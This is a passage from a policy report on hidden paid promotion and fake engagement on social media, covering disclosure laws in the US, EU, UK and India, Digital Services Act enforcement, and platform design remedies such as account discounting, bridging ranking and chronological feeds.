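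TikTok gives approved researchers some data, but with large gaps. Wohlert and colleagues could get transcripts for only 5,690 of their 24,463 videos. They could see comments but not who wrote them, which would have made it very hard to study the comment networks that promoted candidates in Romania. Most users keep their likes private, and collecting reposts was too slow to be practical. The researchers also gathered their data some time after the election, so they may have missed posts that users or TikTok had already deleted.

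### What journalists find instead

Journalists have uncovered many of the paid campaigns by tracing payments and the people involved. Campaign records can prove that someone paid creators, as they did in Tom Steyer's case in California, but they don't necessarily show which posts the money bought. Reporters still had to match the names in the records to social media accounts.

Recruiters also leave evidence, because they have to tell strangers about the work. Steyer's campaign advertised its monthly fee, and the supplement brand Rosabella looked for video editors on LinkedIn. An advert shows what a company wanted to do, though not whether it went ahead. Creators who turn down an offer can be better sources. Kendall Boyle, for example, had emails describing the plan to leave off the label.

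Leaks can be even more revealing. The hacker who broke into Doublespeed gave 404 Media a list of more than 400 accounts, which an outsider would have struggled to compile from TikTok posts. But researchers can't plan around break-ins, and leaks expose only companies with poor security.

A leaked list can still help researchers find other campaigns, much as the messages in Indian WhatsApp groups did. Leaked lists could also make tests of detection software fairer, because they include accounts that the platforms hadn't caught.

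## What must paid promoters disclose?

Software and journalists often can't identify who paid for a post, but the creator and the client know, so many countries require them to tell viewers. How much they must reveal depends largely on what they are promoting. In the United States, a creator must disclose a $30 payment for praising a massage roller but usually not a $25,000 payment for praising a candidate for Congress.

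### American rules for products

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, says in its endorsement guides that creators must disclose any "material connection" with the seller. This means a connection that viewers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the recommendation. Money, free products, family ties, a job at the company and commission on sales all count. The people who earned commission from Rosabella supplements on TikTok Shop therefore had to disclose it, whether or not the brand had ordered their videos.

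The disclosure has to be hard to miss and easy to understand. On social media the FTC expects it to be unavoidable, so "#ad" isn't enough if viewers see it only after tapping "more". The creator, the company that pays and an agency that arranges the deal can all be liable.

The guides explain how the FTC applies a general ban on deceptive practices, and they carry no penalties of their own. The FTC has had stronger powers against bought engagement since October 2024, when its rule on fake reviews took effect. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that August, mostly concerns reviews, but section 465.8 bans trade in "fake indicators of social media influence". These include followers, subscribers, views, likes, shares and comments, according to *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators* (2024), a note by the law firm BCLP.

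Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence*, 2024), a buyer of fake indicators breaks the rule if the buyer knew or should have known that they were fake, and if they materially misrepresent the buyer's influence or importance for a commercial purpose. A seller who knew or should have known that they were fake breaks the rule if customers could use them in this way. A bakery that orders 5,000 likes from a website and displays them to customers seems to meet every condition for a buyer, since it could hardly claim to have thought the likes were real.

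Likes from bots, invented people and hijacked accounts all count as fake. A like from a real person who received a few cents for it is harder to classify, because that person did click the button but may not like the post.

People who knowingly break the rule risk civil penalties of up to $51,744 per violation, the 2024 figure reported by Sherwood News. That is enough to deter almost anyone who expects to be caught. The bakery's likes, by comparison, would cost around €12 at about a quarter of a cent each, the likely price in the NATO centre's 2025 experiment.

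Few buyers have much reason to expect a penalty. In 2019, before the rule existed, the FTC settled with the owner of Devumi, an American company that sold fake followers. The settlement set a judgment of $2.5 million, but he had to pay only $250,000. The *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a standard FTC letter, reminds companies that nobody may buy or sell fake indicators. But the FTC doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under section 465.8 by early December 2026. Many sellers are abroad and take cryptocurrency, so American advertising agencies may be easier targets. The FTC's answers to common questions confirm that these agencies and public relations firms can be liable under the section.

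### The gap for political posts

Section 465.8 doesn't cover a candidate who buys likes to look popular before an election, because it requires a "commercial purpose". The seller might still be liable, since a shop could have used the same likes. The endorsement guides have a similar gap, because they apply to products and services.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaigns for Congress and the presidency, generally requires disclaimers only when someone pays a platform to run an advert, according to CADE. If a campaign pays Instagram $500 to show a video, the video must say who paid for it, but usually nobody has to tell viewers who paid if the campaign gives a creator $500 to post the same video. The FEC has received several proposals for social media rules but, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, has never acted on them.

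Campaigns have to report their spending, but the reports can be misleading. Chuck Park, who ran for Congress in New York, listed a $300 payment to the commentator Josh Greene as "staff salary", though Park later said Greene had never worked for the campaign. Greene posted at least five videos promoting Park, and none mentioned the money. He also took $3,500 from a group supporting Senator Ed Markey, but the money went through his agency, so a search of FEC records for payments to him in that race found nothing. A viewer would have had to know the agency's name and then guess which of its clients the group was paying for.

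In June 2026 Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill that would require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to disclose the payment as clearly as traditional campaign materials do. Takano acknowledges that campaigns could get around it by paying through several layers of contractors. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another bill in July, and it hadn't received a vote by early August, according to Fortune (2026). Democrats had also added influencers to an older bill in March. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

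A few states have their own rules. The *New York Times* counted four, while Austin (2026) counted only California and Texas in *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*. They may have used different definitions. The state rules cover only state and local contests, so even if Michigan had one, it wouldn't apply to the clips praising Haley Stevens, who was running for the US Senate.

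### California's law and the Steyer inquiry

California's 2023 law applies when a campaign committee pays someone to post content that supports or opposes a candidate or ballot measure. The creator must add a legible or audible notice that the committee paid them, and the committee must tell the creator about this duty. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1130* (2026), which amends the law, keeps an exception for committee employees who post on their own accounts, unless posting there is their main job.

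These conditions leave promoters some room to avoid disclosure. The law covers only payment for posting, and Carlos Eduardo Espina said that Tom Steyer's campaign had hired him to advise, not to post. The law also seems not to cover a video about grocery prices that supports no candidate, even if a political group carefully chose the topic.

The law was also hard to enforce. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission could ask a court to order a creator to add the notice, but Fortune reports that this can take months, and by then the election may be over. The law explicitly exempted creators from fines and criminal penalties for leaving out the notice.

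The commission's inquiry into Steyer's campaign began with a video by the creator Isaiah Washington, who hadn't disclosed a $10,000 payment, according to LAist. The video has since disappeared. The two creators who had reported it then filed another complaint about many more posts. Semafor reported that some of the influencers added notices after the complaints, so public attention led to some disclosure before the regulator did.

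The commission closed the case without fines, according to Linzer and colleagues. This is very weak evidence that the creators followed the rules, because the law didn't let the commission fine creators for missing notices. A committee that failed to tell creators about their duty could apparently be fined, but Steyer's campaign said it had told them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1130 on 19 September 2026. Each undisclosed post can bring a $5,000 fine, according to Stan's *California will fine paid political posts $5,000* (2026), and a wilful violation could reportedly mean up to a year in prison. CalMatters' *AB 1130* (2026) confirms that creators and committees are jointly liable, so the regulator can pursue either for the whole fine, and a campaign can't avoid responsibility by arguing that disclosure was the creator's job. Committees must also identify payments for posts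 in their campaign reports, which should make it harder to hide them under "consulting". The June version of the bill had no clause bringing it into force early. If the final version doesn't either, the penalties will normally start on 1 January 2027, after the midterms.

### Is $5,000 enough?

A fine deters creators from hiding payments only if the expected fine is more than they gain by hiding them. Smith found that labelled posts on Instagram got 19% fewer likes than comparable unlabelled ones. Suppose a client would pay 19% less for a labelled political post, and the only risk of leaving off the label is a $5,000 fine. The table shows how likely a creator must be to get caught before adding the label makes financial sense.

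| Fee for the post | Gain from hiding the payment | Chance of a fine needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $5.70 | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | $1,900 | 38% |
| $25,000 | $4,750 | 95% |
| $50,000 | $9,500 | Even certainty isn't enough |

The fine should therefore worry creators in a volume campaign much more than it worries stars. Steyer's campaign paid $50,000 to the meme account Foos Gone Wild, which had posted an interview with him. A client paying that much could cover the fine and still gain overall. But stars also have to consider prison and their reputations, and a client with many undisclosed posts could face many fines.

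On TikTok, clearly labelling a paid political post may get it removed, so disclosure can cost a creator more than the table suggests, and hiding the payment could gain them close to the full fee. CADE notes that some creators avoid platforms' disclosure tools because these can trigger automatic enforcement against political adverts. Katie Porter's campaign agreed to put the notices in the comments, but this didn't work well either. *New York Times* reporters found seven of her creators' notices only after opening a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as potentially offensive, and three other paid posts had no notice.

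Agencies could check for labels before a post goes out, but they may not see this as their job. The head of UnderCurrent, which represents the creator Avery Cyrus, said nobody had asked the company to oversee disclosure for Porter's campaign. The marketplace SideShift says it advises creators to follow the rules and wants clearer laws.

Some creators want common standards too. In the summer of 2026 Rynn Reed, who founded Creator Congress, a group for politically minded influencers, introduced a code that requires members to disclose payments even where the law doesn't. Reed fears "a race to the bottom" without standards. This is plausible, because an honest creator loses work if clients can easily hire someone who will keep quiet. But a voluntary code mostly binds people who were willing to disclose anyway, and a creator who dislikes it can leave.

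### The European Union

EU law covers paid product posts through the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A business misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a post and this is likely to affect what they buy. Influencers who regularly earn money from promotion can count as businesses themselves. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely posing as a consumer. Since 2022 the list has also covered fake reviews and fake "social endorsements", such as likes, that promote products. Authorities therefore don't have to show that a shop's bought likes affected anyone's decision.

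The EU has gone further than the US in regulating political promotion. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since 10 October 2025, covers messages prepared or spread by any means for a political actor, and messages from anyone else that are designed to influence a vote or legislation. It exempts unpaid personal opinions. On this wording, a creator who takes money to support a candidate is publishing a political advert, just as a newspaper would be. The regulation may also cover some of the issue videos that California's law misses, though a regulator would have to show that they were designed to influence a vote or legislation.

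The label must identify the post as a political advert, name the sponsor and lead viewers to a fuller notice with details such as the amount paid. Under these rules, the FameUp creators in Romania would have had to find out and disclose who was paying them, and viewers might have learned of the National Liberal Party's role. The regulation also bans sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election. Fines can reach 6% of annual income or turnover.

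Google responded by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Campaigns that used to buy adverts openly therefore have a stronger reason to pay creators, whose posts can still appear in the same feeds. Nobody seems to have measured how much money has moved to creators. The platforms' public archives recorded political adverts, but no comparable archive records private payments to creators, so researchers can't use the archives to tell whether a party has stopped spending or moved its budget to influencers.

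The regulation still depends on someone discovering the payment. Ex and colleagues found that existing measures against foreign interference, including legislation, are only partly effective. They recommend protecting current laws and clarifying them where necessary.

The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law on influencer marketing, manipulative design and other online practices. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so new duties for creators are probably years away.

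### Britain and India

In the United Kingdom, the Advertising Standards Authority requires adverts to be obviously recognisable as adverts and generally recommends that influencers label them "#ad". It enforces its rules mostly through publicity, and can name creators who repeatedly break them. The Competition and Markets Authority has more power. Since April 2025, it has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

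A separate law covers British election material. Since November 2023, online political adverts have generally had to carry an "imprint" naming the promoter and anyone the promoter is acting for. Parties and candidates also need one on much of their unpaid material. The law avoids part of the American problem, where the duty to disclose depends on whether the money went to a platform or a person.

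India's government issued guidance for influencers in January 2023. Disclosures must appear in a video itself, not just in its description, and must stay on screen throughout a livestream. Under a 2019 law, the consumer authority can fine people up to a million rupees for a misleading endorsement and ban them from endorsing anything for a year. Both penalties increase for repeat offenders. These rules concern goods and services, so they wouldn't have applied to the Indian hashtag campaigns. A rule on paid political posts wouldn't have helped much either, because the organisers apparently didn't pay the participants.

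### How many creators comply?

In 2024 the European Commission and national authorities published a check of 576 influencers. It found that 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five systematically disclosed it. The other 80% would include anyone who labelled most of their adverts but not all, so Nichols and Spencer's description of them as failing to disclose paid promotions can be misread as saying that they never do. Of all the influencers checked, 38% didn't use the platforms' disclosure tools, though some of these used their own wording instead.

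Nichols and Spencer also cite a 2021 British study in which only about 35% of influencers' adverts had clear labels. For political posts, they cite research from 2023 that suggests a similar share, 30% to 35%. The studies looked at different people and used different methods, so the two figures don't establish a trend or show that politics is no worse.

All such figures leave out paid posts that researchers don't recognise as adverts. Suppose 100 posts are paid, 30 have labels and researchers recognise 50 of the other 70 as adverts. They will report that 38% of paid posts have labels (30 out of 80), when the true share is 30%. The better creators are at disguising unlabelled adverts, the higher the reported share will be.

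The campaigns that journalists uncovered and NewsGuard's sting are no more encouraging, though none of that evidence comes from a random sample.

### Do viewers notice the labels?

Disclosure labels only help people who notice them. In a 2016 study, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a web page with an advert styled as a news story. Although the page carried a disclosure, fewer than 8% recognised the story as advertising. In a second, eye-tracking experiment, 90% of participants noticed a label in the middle of the page, but only 40% noticed one at the top, where publishers often put it.

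These percentages may not apply to TikTok, because a phone screen is smaller than a web page and a video moves. But they show how poor compliance and poor visibility could combine. If 35% of paid posts have a clear label and 40% of viewers notice it, then viewers see a label in only 14% of views of paid posts. Perfect compliance would raise this to 40%. If better placement led 90% of viewers to notice the label, the figure would rise to about 32% without any change in compliance. On these figures, regulators could gain almost as much by making labels visible as by making everyone use them.

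Labelled posts get fewer likes, which suggests that some people notice the label, but not that they understand it. The wording probably matters too. For example, a stranger would learn very little from "Growing jenni" in a student's profile, though her employer would understand it.

### Can the state compel a notice?

In the United States, forcing people to add words to their political speech raises constitutional problems. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court held that people have a right to campaign anonymously. A paid creator could argue similarly that her opinion is her own, that the fee didn't change it, and that a compulsory notice makes her sound insincere. Small creators might also stop discussing politics if they feared a $5,000 fine for getting the wording wrong on a post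 that paid them $10.

Supporters of disclosure can point to *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on political speech. Eight of the nine judges in that case also upheld rules requiring political adverts to identify who was responsible for them. Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from speaking, and it helps voters decide how much weight to give a message. McIntyre was also working for her own cause, whereas a paid creator works for a client.

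Disclosure is less of a threat to creators' privacy when the notice identifies the client and not the creator. California suggests a notice that a named committee paid "the author", so a creator can still post under a pseudonym. Her name may still appear in the committee's financial reports, which is a serious drawback if she fears harassment. Exempting payments below a minimum would protect creators who earn very little, but a campaign could then pay hundreds of them just under the limit. Legislators could prevent this by applying the limit to the client's total spending, so that a committee with a large budget would have to ensure disclosure even on posts it bought for $10.

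## What must platforms do, and can better design help?

Disclosure rules rely on creators and clients to admit that a promotion is paid. Platforms control labels, rankings and like counts, so they can limit hidden promotion even when nobody admits to it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most ambitious law on how platforms use these controls. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

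### What the Digital Services Act requires

| Article | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Label adverts, say who paid, and let users declare their own posts as commercial | Creators can choose not to declare |
| 27 | Explain the main ranking criteria in plain language | Platforms can keep the exact weights secret |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections | Platforms choose their own measures |
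| 38 | Offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | The feed can still rank posts by popularity |
| 39 | Keep a public archive of adverts | Undeclared posts don't appear in it |
| 40 | Give researchers data | Platforms often reject requests |

The DSA counts a post as an advert only if someone pays the platform to show it, so a post that someone pays a creator to make doesn't count. Very large platforms must still archive any post that its creator has declared as commercial. A creator who hides a payment therefore keeps the post unlabelled and out of the archive.

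Articles 34 and 35 are the most relevant to fake popularity. The risk assessment must cover the design of the recommendation system and any deliberate manipulation of the service, including through fake or automated accounts. Ex and colleagues give fabricated support for a candidate as an example of what a platform should look for. The European Commission's election guidelines also call for action against bot networks.

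But the companies assess their own risks, and they can use the wrong evidence. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 assessment of "online engagement risks", such as seeing many similar videos that harm a viewer's well-being. TikTok rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard spaces out similar videos that don't break any rule, so the removals can't show whether that safeguard works.

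### Enforcement so far

The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It first issues preliminary findings, which the company can contest. These are the main cases that affect recommendations, adverts or research:

| Date | Company | Subject | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | TikTok | Advert archive | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
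| October 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings |
| December 2025 | X | Checkmarks, advert archive, researchers' access | €120 million fine |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated harmful recommendations | Preliminary findings |
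| December 2026 | Meta | Scam adverts | Preliminary findings |

The fine on X was the first under the DSA, according to the Dutch regulator ACM's *First fine for non-compliance with the DSA*. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmark misled users and exposed them to impersonation scams. All three grounds for the fine are relevant to hidden promotion, because a paid checkmark makes a fake account look genuine, and outsiders need access to adverts and data to trace a campaign.

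X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the company.

Progress on data access has been slow. The European Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, covered researchers' access to data as well as how Meta lets users report illegal content and challenge its decisions. Meta settled the latter two issues through binding commitments on 30 November 2026. The announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, doesn't mention researchers' access.

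The November 2026 case against TikTok concerns users whose recommendations show them video after video about sadness, isolation or body image. It does not address coordinated campaigns. Officials said that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately focusing on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

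The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and less on how long they watch. This could make promoters' work harder, because engagement sellers can't change a user's answer when she tells TikTok that she wants running videos. But it could make their work easier if TikTok responds by giving more weight to likes, which cost a fraction of a cent each to fake.

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) ("EU Commission discovers the rabbit hole at TikTok") that five preliminary findings against TikTok have had no far-reaching consequences. TikTok had paid no DSA fine by 6 November, according to EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. TikTok's commitments on its advert archive show that a case can bring changes without a fine, but the case over Romania's election,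 which deals directly with coordinated manipulation, is still open.

In the newest case, on 3 December, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to adopt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Millions of scam adverts had received billions of views in the EU. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers' identities. That should be easier than identifying who paid a creator, because advertisers pay Meta directly.

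### Do platforms enforce their own rules?

All the big platforms forbid fake accounts, and TikTok also bans political adverts and payments to creators for political posts. The DSA requires platforms to enforce their own rules, although a company can also comply by weakening its rules.

TikTok's ban on paid political posts is hard to enforce because creators are usually paid outside the platform, so it mostly catches those who admit to being paid. Allowing paid political posts with a clear label would at least give creators less reason to hide the payment.

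Companies tend to describe their enforcement with large numbers. Meta told Ex and colleagues that it removed 698 million fake accounts between July and September 2025 and found 99.9% of them before users reported them. That percentage excludes fake accounts that nobody found. In the NATO centre's test, Facebook removed 39% of the fake accounts. If it removed 390 of 1,000 fake accounts on its own and one more after a user complained, it could truthfully say it found 99.7% of the removed accounts before users reported them, even though 609 remained active.

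TikTok reported removing 187,000 fake accounts, 2.9 million fake likes and 2 million fake followers before the 2025 Czech parliamentary elections. Even so, a network of pro-Russian accounts on TikTok drew between 5 and 9 million views. Researchers who monitored that year's Dutch election said that platforms' guidelines "exist primarily for PR purposes". The Czech removals suggest this judgment is too harsh, but they don't show what share of the fake activity TikTok caught.

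Platforms also differ in how many people they employ to check posts. In August 2025, TikTok had 100 Dutch-speaking moderators for 6.7 million users in the Netherlands, Snapchat had 23 for 6.1 million, and X had none for 8.2 million. Software can spot a burst of likes in any language, but it may take a Dutch speaker to notice that a dozen creators are reading from the same script.

Snapchat is stricter and lets only selected publishers and verified "Snap Stars" get political or news content into its public Spotlight feed. The company says it has never seen a coordinated campaign, which could mean that the restriction works or that Snapchat has missed some. The restriction also prevents unknown candidates from reaching strangers through Spotlight.

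### Discounting suspect accounts

A platform may suspect that an account is fake without being sure enough to delete it. It can then count the account's reactions for less. In the earlier scoring example, 1,000 real viewers gave a post a score of 0.12, and 100 bought accounts raised it to 0.56, well above the 0.30 it needed. Suppose the platform counts everything the bought accounts do at one tenth. They now add 50 points instead of 500, and 10 views instead of 100:

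(120 + 50) ÷ (1,000 + 10) ≈ 0.17

The post stays below the 0.30 threshold. To reach it, the buyer would need 383 bought accounts instead of 39, but at a quarter of a cent for each view, like, comment or share, this raises the cost only from about 22 cents to €2.20. The discount therefore doesn't raise the price enough to deter buyers, though larger orders may be easier to notice.

If a platform wrongly flags an account, discounting its likes does less harm than deleting the account. Most flagged accounts may belong to honest people, as the earlier example of false alarms showed. With a discount, those people can still post and read, and their likes still count for something.

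Discounting every new account is cruder, because it can block a video that genuine newcomers like. Suppose 800 established users and 200 newcomers see a video about applying to university. The established users' reactions earn 96 points and the newcomers' earn 240, so the video scores 0.34 and passes. If the platform counts newcomers at one tenth, the score falls to 0.15 and the video fails.

Ex and colleagues suggest that platforms could limit the reach of new accounts, and of old ones that suddenly become active, before an election. They acknowledge that this would affect all new accounts. Some genuine volunteers join only when an election is near. Professional operators would have time to prepare by buying older accounts or hijacking real ones as the Turkish sellers did.

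A platform could also limit how much any one account's activity counts. Szymielewicz and Głowacka's *Fixing Recommender Systems* (2023) cites a study of US Facebook pages and groups in which the top 1% of accounts produced 35% of the interactions. If Facebook counted only an account's first few reactions each day, those accounts would lose much of their influence. But the fake accounts in the NATO centre's 2025 test averaged only about three actions each, so a daily limit would hardly affect them.

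European users have some protection against mistakes. Under the DSA text published by the Council of the European Union, a platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules must tell the user why. The user then has at least six months to complain, and the platform can't leave the decision to software alone. The duty to explain doesn't cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform needn't notify a network that sells fake watches. It may still have to notify a network of fake voters, which would alert the operator that the platform had noticed. The duty may not apply when a platform gives all new accounts less weight, because being new doesn't break a rule.

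### Hiding counts

Instagram has let users hide like counts since 2021. Buying likes can't impress viewers who don't see the count. The music experiment suggests that hiding counts could also spread attention more evenly.

If a platform hides like counts from viewers, its ranking system can still use them, so bought likes could still get a post into more feeds. A buyer who wants visible approval could instead pay for comments and choose their wording.

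Honest newcomers would lose a way to show that people like their work, and shoppers would lose some useful information. If platforms also hid who had liked a post, investigators would lose evidence. For example, researchers traced the Dutch party leader's bought likes to the seller in Vietnam through a distinctive pattern in the accounts' usernames.

### Slowing sudden spikes

A circuit breaker holds back a fast-growing post or hashtag until someone has checked it. In the trending example, 200 hired accounts raised a slogan from 25 posts an hour to 1,025, which gave it a surge of 200. A platform could place a one-hour hold on anything with a surge above 50. The organiser could still add up to 250 posts an hour without triggering the check, but the slogan would face more competition for a place on the trending list.

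The delay would harm a cryptocurrency promoter most, because they need buyers quickly, while a political party with a month left before the vote could wait. Ex and colleagues note that a platform can only take a livestream offline once it has begun, so checks before publication can't work for livestreams.

News of an earthquake also spreads suddenly, and an hour's delay could be dangerous. A platform could exempt established news outlets, but the first reports often come from ordinary people on the spot. A campaigner might abuse the circuit breaker by buying fake posts for a rival's genuine hashtag, so that the platform holds it back. Reviewers would need to work quickly and understand the language of the posts, which would be a problem for Dutch hashtags on a platform with no Dutch-speaking moderators.

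### Ranking by approval across opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people from opposing groups. X uses a similar principle for Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. It displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

In a hypothetical feed, 500 people from each of two political groups see two posts. A post's ordinary score is its total likes divided by its views. Its bridging score is the square root of the two groups' approval rates multiplied together.

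| Post | Group A likes it | Group B likes it | Ordinary score | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warning | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Attack on B's candidate | 30% | 2% | 16% | 8% |
| The attack, with 100 bought accounts posing as A | 42% | 2% | 24% | 9% |
| The attack, with 100 bought accounts posing as B | 30% | 18% | 24% | 23% |

The ordinary score ranks the attack above the warning, and bridging reverses the order. Under bridging, bought accounts that pose as group A hardly help the attack. But accounts that pose as group B nearly triple its score, so the buyer would use them to fake support from opponents. How well bridging resists manipulation therefore depends on how hard it is to pose convincingly as a member of a group. AI-run accounts that each have a political history could make that easier to do.

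Bridging would do little to stop fake enthusiasm for a face cream, because the two political groups have no reason to disagree about the cream. It could also bury honest causes that one group strongly opposes, including some that most people later support. The cost to platforms is uncertain, but people may see fewer adverts if they react less to posts that everyone finds agreeable.

### Chronological feeds

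Article 38 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires only an option "not based on profiling". This feed doesn't have to be chronological, although Ex and colleagues describe it that way. A platform could comply by showing everyone the country's most-liked posts. That might be easier to manipulate than a personalised feed, since a buyer who got one post onto the list would reach everyone using it.

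A chronological feed of followed accounts resists bought likes much better because likes don't affect the order, but it rewards frequent posting. If someone follows 99 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 20 times a day, that account supplies 17% of the feed.

With a chronological feed, campaigners would probably spend more on creators who already have large followings, and those creators could raise their prices. Campaigns that rely on many posts from unknown accounts would lose most of their audience. Honest newcomers would too, so a chronological feed partly protects people who are already famous.

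Platforms have a strong financial reason to resist offering a chronological feed, since people spend less time on it. Ex and colleagues report that the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom won a preliminary court order requiring Meta to let users keep the chronological feed as their default. Without that option, users who prefer it may have to select it repeatedly, and many will give up.

### Proving that each account belongs to a person

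A proof-of-personhood system lets people show that they are human and haven't already registered, ideally without revealing who they are. For example, a trusted organisation could check a passport once and issue an anonymous digital credential. The company World issues credentials to people who let it scan their irises.

If a platform accepted one account per credential, the operator of 1,100 phones would need credentials from 1,100 people. If people rented out their credentials for €5 each, the 383 accounts in the discounting example would cost about €1,900 instead of a few euros. But people might accept less, especially in poor countries, and some would have their credentials stolen.

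The risks to privacy are serious even if the credential is anonymous. A dissident has to trust that nobody can connect it to her passport, and people can't replace their irises if the scans leak. People without documents might be unable to join, and platforms would lose users who found registration too much trouble. A milder version would let anyone open an account but count only verified people's likes, though unverified users would then have less influence.

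Paid creators would easily pass a proof-of-personhood test because they are real people. The test can show that 100 accounts belong to 100 people, but not that those people believe what they say.

In 2025, X took a less intrusive step by showing where many accounts operate from. This helps expose accounts like those run from West Africa that posed as Dutch users. But operators can disguise their location with software, and honest users, such as exiles, may have good reasons not to reveal theirs.

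### Re-ordering feeds on X

Some researchers have tested ranking changes without a platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) report a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others.

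Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party, by just over two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more of them made people feel colder by about the same amount. The researchers found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans. They assigned people to the groups at random, so the results are strong evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents.

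The experiment is much weaker evidence that re-ordering would defeat hidden campaigns. It didn't test fake engagement or measure whether anyone changed their vote, and ten days is too short to show a lasting effect. This ranking would reduce the reach of an angry post from a fake account, but not of a cheerful endorsement by a secretly paid creator. Campaigners could adapt by making their messages politer.

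Someone also has to decide which posts count as anti-democratic. If a platform's model classified harsh criticism of a party as hostility to its voters, it could hide legitimate opposition. A platform's owner could use the same technique to make people angrier, and users might not notice.

### The Rathenau Institute's proposals

Ex and colleagues, who work with the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research organisation, propose action on platform design, access to information and society's resilience. They list ten possible changes to recommendation and moderation, including bridging, circuit breakers and lower reach for suspect accounts. They suggest that parliament ask each platform whether it has tested these changes and, if it has rejected any, why. Companies would still choose how to rank content, but would find it harder to ignore an idea without explanation.

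One of the more promising ideas is to ask users whether they found a post valuable. If the platform picks users at random, someone buying likes can't decide which accounts will answer. If 1% of accounts are fake, a survey of 1,000 accounts would include about ten fake ones, however many likes the fake accounts had given. But few people answer surveys, so a new post might have no answers during its first hours, when bought likes matter most.

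The institute also wants governments to consider reducing platforms' dependence on advertising, which rewards them for keeping people online. Ex and colleagues accept that users might then have to pay more. Some people would no doubt prefer a free feed with manipulation to paying €8 a month for one without it.

Another proposal is middleware, which would let users choose who ranks their feed. An Instagram user might pick a newspaper or her local sports club. A trick that worked on one ranking provider might then fail on another. But a sports club probably couldn't afford a team to look for fake accounts, and it wouldn't have the platform's private data about accounts. Bluesky already lets users choose feeds designed by others, but all the NATO centre's fake engagement stayed up there, so letting users choose their feeds doesn't remove the need to look for fake accounts.

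Ex and colleagues want an independent system for detecting interference, to give outsiders better access to information. They warn that politicians could misuse the definition of interference, for example by applying it to their critics. Senior US politicians already accuse the EU of using the DSA for censorship. Ex and colleagues reply that the DSA makes platforms answer for how they handle risks and doesn't dictate what people may say. That describes the law fairly, but a company that fears a large fine may still remove more than it has to.

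The proposals also focus on foreign states. Anyone running a detection system for that purpose would have no reason to examine the dating app whose paid creator kept promising to leave her husband, although the same methods could expose both kinds of campaign.

Changes to ranking can also have unwanted effects. In 2018, Facebook began to reward "meaningful social interactions" and gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Szymielewicz and Głowacka recount that European political parties then complained that they had to post far more negative material to get attention. Facebook eventually reversed the change.

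Ex and colleagues therefore want platforms to monitor changes and adjust them. A platform could show half its users the current ranking and the other half a new one, while independent researchers bought the same fake engagement for matched posts in each half. The better ranking would be the one where the fake engagement attracted fewer additional real viewers. Only the platform can count those viewers, so the test would need its cooperation or a regulator with the power to demand the figures.
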